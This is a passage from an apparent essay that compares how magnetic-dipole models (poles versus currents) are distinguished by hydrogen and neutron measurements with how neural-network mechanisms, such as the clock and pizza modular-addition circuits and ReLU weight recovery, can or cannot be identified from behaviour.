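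In the same year Donald Hughes and M. T. Burgy reflected neutrons from magnetised iron mirrors. A slow neutron reflects completely from a polished surface if it arrives at a shallow enough angle, and the largest angle at which this happens depends on the neutron's potential energy inside the material. The nuclei in iron contribute about 210 billionths of an electronvolt to this energy. When the magnetisation runs along the surface, any magnetic charge in the pole model is on the far edges of the mirror and adds almost nothing. In the current model, B inside the iron is about 2.1 T, which raises or lowers the energy by roughly 130 billionths of an electronvolt, depending on which way the neutron's moment points.

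For neutrons with a typical room-temperature energy of 0.025 electronvolts, the pole model predicts a single critical angle of about 0.17°. The current model predicts two, 0.21° for one orientation of the neutron and 0.10° for the other. Hughes and Burgy found two critical angles, as the current model predicts.

Neutron physicists now use the contact term as a routine correction. For example, *A Complete Approach to Determine the 3He neutron incoherent scattering length b_i* (2023) includes a contact field of (2/3)μ0M when calculating how far neutron spins turn in a cell of polarised helium-3 gas.

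### Two force laws

The models also give different formulas for the force on a dipole, which *Dipoles at rest* (1992) derives for both kinds. For a fixed moment m in a steady outside field, they are:

current loop: F = ∇(m·B)

pair of poles: F = (m·∇)B

The force on a loop points in the direction in which m·B rises fastest. The force on a pair of poles comes from the difference between the field at one pole and the field at the other, so it depends on how B changes along the line between them. A standard identity connects the two:

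∇(m·B) = (m·∇)B + m×(∇×B)

The laws therefore agree unless B has a curl at the dipole, which in a steady field requires an electric current at the dipole's position. Suppose a current of uniform density J flows through a thick wire, and a dipole sits on the wire's axis with its moment m at right angles to the current. Both laws give a force of ½μ0Jm, but in opposite directions. As with the hole in the magnet, an ordinary bar magnet cannot serve as the dipole because the current would flow around it, but a neutron inside the wire could, at least in principle.

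Inside magnetised matter, the pole law uses μ0H in place of B. In a steady field with no other current at the dipole, the forces given by the pole and current laws then differ by μ0∇(m·M), the gradient of the same energy difference that appears in hydrogen. Mansuripur agrees that theorists need this extra term to explain the hydrogen and neutron results, but he points out that the extra forces come in equal and opposite pairs. If a neutron is inside a piece of iron, the extra force on the neutron cancels the extra force on the iron, so both laws give the same total force on the pair.

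Mansuripur uses this to defend a force law that Albert Einstein and Jakob Laub proposed in 1908, which treats magnetic dipoles by analogy with electric ones. By his account, it gives the same total force and torque on any isolated object as the standard Lorentz law, which acts on charges and currents, once one subtracts "hidden momentum". This is the momentum that relativity assigns to a stationary current loop in an electric field. Measurements on rigid magnets therefore cannot distinguish the two laws, but measurements of how the force is spread through a material that deforms could. Mansuripur thinks the limited evidence of this kind favours Einstein and Laub.

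The current and pole models both predict that a rod becomes shorter and fatter when magnetised. In the current model, this happens because the field pushes outwards on the current around the rod, and in the pole model, because the opposite poles attract each other. Real rods may lengthen or shorten, depending on their composition and crystal structure, so Mansuripur concludes that measuring these changes in shape cannot support either model.

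Other physicists dispute parts of this. Franklin (2015), in *What is the force on a magnetic dipole?*, holds that ∇(m·B) is correct even when the fields change with time and that it should not be adjusted for hidden momentum. Schulte Westhoff (2026), in *The Mechanics of Macroscopic Electrodynamics*, argues that only the Lorentz form is mechanically consistent, because in the rival forms the power delivered to the matter does not match the work done by the force. He also argues that macroscopic measurements cannot determine how the energy is divided inside a material without a model of its microscopic structure. The dispute over force laws remains open, but it does not affect the hydrogen or neutron results, which all sides accept.

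### Poles as a calculation and poles as a claim

Despite the hydrogen result, a calculation with poles can still give the right answer. *Magnetic hyperfine interaction made easier* (Saslow, 2024) reverses the problem and calculates the electron's field at the proton. The electron's magnetisation is its moment multiplied by the density of its cloud. At the centre of the atom, this is about 20 million A/m, more than ten times the limit for iron, and μ0M is 25.1 T.

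The cloud thins out gradually, so we can treat it as a nest of uniformly magnetised spheres, all centred on the proton. Each contributes −1/3 of its own μ0M to μ0H at the centre, or +2/3 to B. Adding them up gives these values at the proton:

from bound poles: μ0H = −8.4 T

from bound currents: B = +16.7 T

Saslow then adds μ0M to the pole result and gets −8.4 + 25.1 = 16.7 T, the same as from the currents. Bound poles are a correct way to calculate B, and the calculated splitting is correct as long as the last step uses B.

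Mansuripur makes the same point about the contact term. He insists that current-type and pole-type dipoles have identical interiors, because in both cases the sphere has a magnetisation M and B inside it is (2/3)μ0M. This is true of the pole method as he defines it, with M as a separate ingredient, but not of two literal magnetic charges with empty space between them. With literal charges, there would be no M to add, a proton between them would be in a field of −8.4 T, and hydrogen would emit at 42 cm. The measurements rule out this literal picture but not his method of calculation. His preferred force law is also insufficient here, since it describes only the total force on overlapping particles. To find the energy of one particle inside another, he adds the missing term, −μ0m·M, separately, whereas the current model already contains it.

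It is less clear how much the same measurements reveal about currents. Mohr calculates the splitting from Dirac's relativistic equation and finds no contact interaction. The energy comes from an integral over all distances from the proton, and the contact term appears only as an approximation for slow electrons, when part of that integral turns into a surface term at the centre. Relativity raises the splitting by less than 0.01%, but Mohr sees no reason to regard the contact term as physically significant. If he is right, the common explanation that the electron samples the field inside the proton depends on the approximation. This does not support literal poles, because Dirac's electron interacts with magnetism through its charge and current.

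No one has found a current loop inside an electron either. Mansuripur, who accepts that the evidence for the current model is strong, asks what the loop's diameter would be, how fast its charge would circulate, and whether all of that charge would be negative. Schulte Westhoff notes that for an electron of the usual assumed size, the charge would have to move faster than light. He also objects that the loop needs an unexplained source of energy. When an ordinary loop moves into a magnetic field, induction changes its current, and keeping the current constant takes a battery or something like it. An electron's magnetic moment never changes, yet classical physics has no equivalent of the battery to explain this. A pair of fixed magnetic charges would not need one, so he prefers the pole model for classical calculations despite the hydrogen data. His objection shows that a classical loop is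 a poor account of the electron, but it does not change the wavelength that the pole model predicts.

A disagreement among physics teachers raises the more basic question of whether an electron's magnetic moment has to be made of anything. In a 2022 note in the *American Journal of Physics*, Stephen Fahy and Colm O'Sullivan disputed the common textbook statement that all magnetic phenomena are due to electric charges in motion. They object that an electron's moment is intrinsic. It belongs to a point and has a fixed magnitude, and it is not the limit of a shrinking current loop or pair of poles. On this view, spin lies outside classical physics. The objection applies to ordinary magnets because most of iron's magnetism comes from electron spin and very little from electrons moving around nuclei.

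Griffiths (2022), in *Reply to: All magnetic phenomena are NOT due to electric charges in motion*, says that most experiments seem to favour Ampère's current loop over magnetic charges as the source of the electron's moment, though there is some ambiguity in how to interpret them. He agrees without reservation with Fahy and O'Sullivan that the moment is intrinsic, and adds that, if so, asking whether it consists of currents or poles is "perhaps not even a meaningful question". He still thinks teachers should give the classical explanation of magnetism and admit its limits, rather than pretend that intrinsic spin fits into classical theory. But he accepts that the textbook statement is true only within classical electrodynamics, and he promises to revise his own textbook.

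## The view that matching behaviour leaves the mechanism open

A mechanism determines a behaviour, but many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. For this reason, He and colleagues call behaviour weak evidence for claims about mechanism. They think it is worse than weak for claims about consciousness, because a network trained on human writing reproduces the outward signs of experience whether or not it has any experience.

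People who hold this view add that training does not narrow the set of possible mechanisms much, since it usually rewards only good outputs. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, objects that researchers train models for their outputs but interpret them through their internals. A sufficiently complicated reversible transformation can make a layer's activations unintelligible without changing what the network does, if the next layer undoes it. Similar internals can also go with different outputs, as *Not all solutions are created equal* shows for simple two-layer networks.

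### Two formulas for exclusive or

The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two formulas for it are:

- Formula 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Formula 2: (A and not B) or (not A and B)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the intermediate values on all four inputs are:

| Input AB | Formula 1: A or B | Formula 1: A and B | Formula 2: A and not B | Formula 2: not A and B | Output of both |
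|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Formulas 1 and 2 give the same output for every input. But Formula 1 has the same intermediate values for 01 and 10, so those values don't determine which input was true. Formula 2 has different intermediate values for 01 and 10, but the same ones for 00 and 11.

The choice of formula matters if someone wants to reuse the intermediate values. Suppose an engineer adds a warning light that should come on when only A is true. Formula 2 already computes that signal, but it can't be worked out from the intermediate values of Formula 1. If the light should instead come on when both inputs are true, the engineer needs Formula 1.

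### Units that cancel

We can also make a new mechanism by adding two units to any network that are identical except for their outgoing weights, which are 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on every input.

Other added units cancel only on the inputs that someone has tested. The two-unit network from the opening section computes |a − b|. We can add three units, max(0, a + b), max(0, a) and max(0, b), with outgoing weights of 1, −1 and −1. For inputs 5 and 3, they contribute 8 − 5 − 3 = 0, and they cancel whenever neither input is negative. For −1 and 2, they contribute 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, so the network returns 2 instead of 3. Cancelling units correspond to the ring magnet, which has no outside field.

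In Sun and Toneva's framework, a circuit that reproduces a network's outputs still does so when padded with a variable that does not affect the output. Padding therefore shows that infinitely many mechanisms fit the same behaviour, but only in a trivial way. They also hold that changes to components irrelevant to the behaviour should not change the interpretation. On that view, a padded network has the same mechanism as the original, with irrelevant parts added. Unpadded networks that behave the same but work differently would be a more serious challenge to the claim that behaviour determines mechanism.

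### Same picture, different internals

The two skull-drawing networks from the opening section are an example. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the software varied the weights and connections of their networks to produce the next generation. The site set no target, and one line of descent led to the skull.

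In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into standard layers without changing its computation. They made the second network by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it to reproduce the skull with gradient descent, the usual training method. In the evolved network, the symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

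Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network do a job that one part could do, such as drawing the two sides of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The difference showed when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers chose the printed examples to try to show both networks at their best, but they also published the complete set.

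One objection is that the trained network might look orderly if its activations were combined rather than viewed unit by unit, though Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely. They also changed many weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the activations are viewed. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not.

These networks are tiny, and the idea that large language models are fractured in the same way is a hypothesis. But the complaint about padding doesn't apply to this example, because ordinary training produced the second mechanism.

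The difference also affects what the networks do after further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute |x|, with a single weight setting the slope on both sides of zero. They compared these with networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a new slope and back, using only inputs of zero or more, and then tested them on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, but only when the new slope was close to the old one, because a large jump could break the shared structure. The image networks gave a similar result.

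Gradient descent does not always lead to the messier kind of network. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to draw the same butterfly, penalising one of them when a separate network could not easily compress and reconstruct its activations. The two butterflies were nearly identical, but the penalised network's activations followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. Knowing how a network was trained may therefore help someone guess which kind of mechanism it has when its behaviour does not reveal it.

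### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about different mechanisms for one task concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Each network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. The networks learned to represent the numbers as points on several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

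An ordinary clock face shows both of the algorithms that Zhong and colleagues described. Each hour is 30° and 12 o'clock is 0°. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already identified, adds the angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply them, using the identities

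cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two inputs, inside the circle. If two pairs have the same sum, their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is again 1 o'clock. The network can double the angle using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary units because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

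For inputs at angles x and y, a candidate answer at angle z receives these scores:

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| cos(x + y − z)

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, in units of the circle's radius. It leads to different scores for the correct answer:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
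| 11 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but their sum is different, so the midpoint can't determine the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, although some come close. Using several circles helps because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

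Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer. In the standard kind, a step called attention calculates how strongly to weight each part of the input, which can provide the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. In the other, they fixed the weighting in advance. Several tests suggested that the standard network used the clock algorithm and the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm.

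One test measured how the scores change when the point for either input moves slightly. In the pizza algorithm, only the midpoint of the two points matters, so moving either point has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The average similarity of the two effects was 99.37% in the fixed-attention network and 33.36% in the standard one.

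Another test, "distance irrelevance", uses only the score of the correct answer. It compares how much this score varies among pairs of inputs that are the same distance apart with how much it varies overall. A value near 0 means the distance largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

The researchers also removed all but one of the circles. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and at certain distances between the inputs it got every answer wrong, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the standard one 100%. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about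 75%.

The clock formula did not fit the standard network perfectly either. With one circle left, the correct answer's score varied with the sum of the inputs, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the network carried out the last step imprecisely. They also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that did not use circles.

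### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They base their description of this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about combining remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

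In the networks, each unit responds to a group of answers that are neighbours on its circle. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so the groups differ, and the correct answer is the one they have in common. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors that would give exact remainders.

McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles needed would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the divisor, here 59). They found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks. In many training settings, they could also replace first-layer units with a wave in one input plus a wave in the other without losing accuracy. They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that can be programmed with either a queue or a linked list, so the clock and the pizza could still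 be different circuits that implement the same algorithm.

Later that year, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are nearly the same. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the first-layer signals for a single circle. Both the "pizza" and the "clock" network produced a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm should produce a ring. They conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

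They then trained many more networks and recorded which inputs activated each unit most strongly. On a measure of how much these patterns differed, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while the most dissimilar pair of architectures was 0.29 apart.

However, when they repeated the earlier tests, the two kinds of transformer still differed strongly in how similarly they responded to changes in either input, although neither test classified every network correctly. In the standard transformers, a few units also responded to the sum of the inputs, which takes some multiplication. "Nearly the same" describes most units fairly, but the attention step still makes a difference.

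Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied networks that receive the two inputs side by side instead of added together. These networks produce a doughnut-shaped surface, which they put in the same family as the disc because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. But flattening loses information. On the clock face, the disc places the pair 1 and 7 at the same point as the pair 2 and 8, while the doughnut keeps the two pairs apart. The two XOR formulas differed in the same way, so anyone who counts those as two mechanisms should probably also count the disc and the doughnut as two.

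Later papers describe the mechanism in several ways. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a kind of majority vote, in which each unit's contribution is biased but the errors cancel when the network adds the contributions together.

Algorithms sometimes look different because of how researchers display the data. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every available wave frequency, whereas those trained on modular addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the order of the numbers. If we write each number as a power of a fixed number, multiplication becomes addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers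 are ordered by exponent, the multiplication algorithm resembles the one for addition.

Other differences are harder to explain away. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama-3.1-8B solves problems about hours and weekdays by first computing the ordinary sum, such as 10 + 3 = 13, and then converting it to a position in the cycle, here 1 o'clock. The intermediate result distinguishes 13 from 1, but the clock and pizza algorithms do not.

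Whether two mechanisms count as different depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva point out that if we describe a network as a single step from input to output, all networks with the same behaviour have the same mechanism, but if we include every weight and unit, almost any change produces a new one. The dispute over modular addition lies between these extremes, and there is evidence for both sides. The shared algorithm makes predictions that could have failed, such as the slow growth in the number of circles. The pizza algorithm correctly predicted which sums a network would get wrong after losing most of its circles, and the more abstract description leaves out the detail needed for this prediction.

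### Would more test inputs settle the matter?

One reply to this argument is that researchers should test more inputs. This works when the mechanisms compute different functions and the tests so far have missed the difference. For example, Lehman and Stanley note that |x| matches a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. At x = 2, however, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0.

The choice of inputs matters more than the number. Srinivas observes that two models can agree at infinitely many points and still differ greatly in their gradients (how steeply their outputs change). For example, x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. A test at x = 0.25 would tell them apart. A commenter on Srinivas's essay thought the practical problem was models that agree "nearly everywhere of interest", because people have little reason to test the inputs where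 such models differ.

Well-chosen questions can also reveal something about a language model's internals. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. This suggests the model did not have one general procedure for addition. But Kumar and colleagues warn that a larger model might answer every such question correctly and still use separate procedures.

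More detailed outputs can help distinguish two mechanisms even when there are no more inputs to test. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and two networks that answer all of them correctly give identical answers. Zhong and colleagues could still tell their two networks apart without examining the internals, because their distance test used the scores from which the networks choose their answers. The scores do not fully determine the mechanism either, since someone could build a clock network and add a final step that multiplies its scores by the pizza factor.

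If two mechanisms compute the same function, testing more inputs cannot tell them apart. The table above covers all four XOR inputs, and the skull picture covers every input to the networks that draw it. More inputs also cannot distinguish the recurrent and feed-forward networks that He and colleagues constructed, at the delay they chose, or any two networks related by a symmetry of the weights. Testing can narrow the candidates only to the mechanisms that compute one particular function.

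Developers can reduce the number of mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour by restricting what they build. *Not all solutions are created equal* finds that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have less freedom in their internals and must use representations suited to the task. Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth, so that their gradients are less arbitrary. Such measures have to be in place during training, so they do not help someone who wants to know how an existing network works and can only query it.

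## The view that enough access fixes the mechanism

For some networks, the outputs alone are enough to determine almost everything inside. The known results mostly concern networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). An experimenter who knows the exact output of such a network for every real-valued input can often work out all its weights, apart from changes that do not affect the output.

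*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proved a version of this view by studying where a network's output bends. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed how to find the bends by choosing inputs and observing outputs, and how to recover the weights from the bends.

### How bends reveal the units

A ReLU unit is off when its weighted sum is negative and on when the sum is positive. As long as no unit switches, the output changes at a steady rate as the input moves. When a unit switches, the rate usually changes, so a graph of the output bends there.

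Networks A and B from the opening section, which both compute |a − b| on positive inputs, show how this works. Hold b at 1 and let a increase:

| Value of a | Slope of A's output | Slope of B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Above 1 | +1 | +1 |

Network A's output bends only at a = 1. Network B's also bends at a = 0, where its second hidden unit, max(0, a), switches on. When both inputs vary, B's output bends along three lines, a = b, a = 0 and b = 0, one for each hidden unit. Both of A's hidden units switch along a = b. If an experimenter tests only positive inputs, B's two extra lines lie on the edge of the tested region, so the networks look identical to her.

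The position of a line gives the ratio between a unit's incoming weights. The change in slope gives the product of an incoming weight and the outgoing weight. For example, B's slope rises by 2 at a = 1 because the first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. An incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of ½ would produce the same rise, since

2 max(0, a − b) = ½ max(0, 4a − 4b)

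In general, for a unit with weighted sum s and outgoing weight v, and any positive number c,

v max(0, s) = (v/c) max(0, cs)

This is the rescaling symmetry from the opening section. A negative c would not work because it would turn the unit on when it should be off.

Units in deeper layers differ because their boundaries can bend. Suppose the first layer computes h1 = max(0, a) and h2 = max(0, b), and a unit in the second layer computes max(0, h1 + h2 − 1). When a and b are both positive, this unit switches along the line a + b = 1. When a is negative, h1 is zero, so the unit switches along b = 1. Its boundary runs horizontally until a = 0, then turns downwards. If the weight on h1 were 2, the sloping part would follow 2a + b = 1 and the turn would be sharper. An observer can therefore work out the weight between h1 and the second-layer unit from the angle of the turn.

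The boundaries of first-layer units are straight throughout. Rolnick and Körding proved that a later unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, under conditions that most of their argument depends on. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, the units are in the same layer.

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm queries the network at points along a line and compares the slopes between neighbouring points to narrow down where each bend is. Next it tests points near the bend to find the boundary's direction, and then points far away to see whether the boundary continues in a straight line. If it does, the boundary belongs to the first layer. To recover later layers, the algorithm follows their boundaries from one crossing to the next. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks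 with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

The method needs real-valued inputs because bends occur between the points a short list of test cases would cover. For example, ReLU versions of the two XOR formulas can agree on all four inputs of 0s and 1s, but when both inputs are ½, one returns 1 and the other returns 0. Someone typing prompts into a language model cannot use this method, since there is no text halfway between two words.

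### What exact outputs leave open

Even exact outputs do not reveal the order of the units within a layer. A layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same outputs if the weights move with the units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering preserves the outputs whatever rule the units apply, whereas rescaling requires a rule like ReLU, for which doubling a unit's sum doubles its activation.

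Networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, have a different symmetry. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s). Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved in 1994 that the outputs of a tanh network determine both its architecture and its weights, apart from the order of the units and these sign changes.

Phuong and Lampert proved a narrower theorem for ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. Each such architecture has at least one network whose outputs determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling. This holds only when the network is compared with others of the same architecture, excluding degenerate cases such as networks with units that cancel out. They did not prove that most networks have this property, and they suggested that typical ones may not, because the boundaries in these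 networks may cross too rarely to show which layer each belongs to.

Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies to any individual network that meets its conditions, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions. It requires that the boundaries of every two connected units cross, and that the output's slope change wherever a unit switches. The example above would violate the slope condition if its second-layer unit were alone in its layer. When a is near zero and b is below 1, that unit is off, so the output is constant and doesn't reveal the first-layer unit switching at a = 0. Phuong and Lampert avoid this problem by building a network in which every hidden layer has at least one active unit for every input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) also looks for conditions sufficient to recover the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

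Some networks have further symmetries, which researchers call hidden. Suppose two second-layer units receive the activations h1 and h2, and the network adds their results:

- Version 1: max(0, h1 + 3h2) + max(0, 3h1 + h2)
- Version 2: max(0, h1 + 2h2) + max(0, 3h1 + 2h2)

Since h1 and h2 come from ReLU units, they are never negative, so the second-layer units never switch off. Both versions therefore output 4h1 + 4h2 on every input. If h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, the second-layer activations are 5 and 7 in version 1 and 4 and 8 in version 2, and the total is 12 in both. No reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other. The units also stay on after any small change to these weights, so the match is not a rare coincidence.

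Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that every architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input includes some networks without hidden symmetries. Phuong and Lampert had conjectured that their theorem would not extend beyond architectures whose layers stay the same width or shrink. In experiments on networks with random starting weights, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as they get wider.

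Checking a network layer by layer does not rule out hidden symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable, but the network as a whole is not.

### Nearly equal outputs

Recovering weights from outputs requires exact outputs, but in practice people compare networks whose outputs are only close. Phuong and Lampert warned that many more networks might match a given function approximately than exactly. A later result shows how much networks with close outputs can differ internally.

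Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025) studied a family of models that includes common image classifiers and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each model turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and has a list of the same length for each possible answer. It scores an answer by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and it gives higher-scoring answers higher probabilities.

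Earlier theorems show that if two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for every answer to every input, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. The theorems assume that the representations are varied enough to fill the space available to them.

The guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are merely close. Nielsen and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence that one observation provides for the true probabilities over a rival set. It is zero only if the two sets are identical. They proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their representations.

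Their construction gives each answer a vector. The vectors have equal length and point in different directions, like the numbers on a clock face. The second model assigns the same directions to different answers. For a picture of a cat, both models produce a representation close to their own "cat" direction, but the neighbouring direction might belong to "dog" in one model and "truck" in the other. If the vectors are long, both models give "cat" almost all the probability, so the neighbours barely affect the output. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score for the representations, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

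A related pattern appeared in networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. In one training run, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, while in another they lay between those of automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. On an artificial task, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that the mathematical worst case may overstate the problem for large models.

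The missing information is still in the outputs, in the tiny probabilities of unlikely answers. Nielsen and colleagues devised another measure that compares the logarithms of probabilities, so these answers count too. They proved that if two models are close enough on this measure, their representations must be similar. The trained image networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply, and the theorem covers only the last representation before the output. Reconstructing a magnet from many small blocks is fragile for much the same reason. Exact measurements determine the answer, but noise easily hides the differences between measurements that would distinguish one answer from another.

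### What a finite experiment can establish

An experimenter who can open the network can record its units and intervene on them, though only a limited number of times, so she does not have to rely on tiny differences in its output. He and colleagues set out a general theory of what such experiments can establish.

In this theory, a design specifies which states the experimenter may set and which units she records. A claim is a one-sided statement about the mechanism, such as "at most three units are enough to carry this information". A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α, whatever the network's mechanism and however long the experiment lasts.

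Whether the experiment can support the claim depends on the information distance, D*:

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ), Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false and any at the boundary. Each a is a type of trial, wₐ is the share of trials of that type, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of the trial's outcomes. The KL divergence measures how much evidence one trial provides against θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the hardest rival to rule out, when the experimenter uses the best mix of trials.

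An experimenter can certify a claim exactly when D* is positive. If D* is zero, some rival produces the same data, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, and no number of trials helps. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. He and colleagues prove that an adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as α gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

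For example, suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units passes an interchange test more than 90% of the time, and the best set actually passes 94% of the time. The hardest rival is a mechanism in which that set passes exactly 90% of the time. The information distance is

D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, so the minimum is 293 interventions. In simulated audits of a recurrent network with this success rate, the researchers' best certificate required a median of about 1,280 interventions. If the set passed 92% of the time, the minimum would be about 1,260, because halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum.

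### The pair that only an internal measurement separates

The clearest case of D* = 0 is the pair of networks from the opening section whose outputs are identical at a chosen delay. The recurrent network has four units. At each step, every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three were on, but random errors limit its reliability to between 78% and 85%. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 69.7%. The input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

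After two steps in the recurrent network, the starting state of unit 1 has reached the output by three routes, and the starting states of the other units by two routes each. Pairs of copies cancel in an odd-or-even calculation, so the output is one copy of unit 1's starting state, which is the input, plus noise. It matches the input 57.8% of the time. The chain copies the input twice, and its output is right if both copies are right or both are wrong, which also happens 57.8% of the time.

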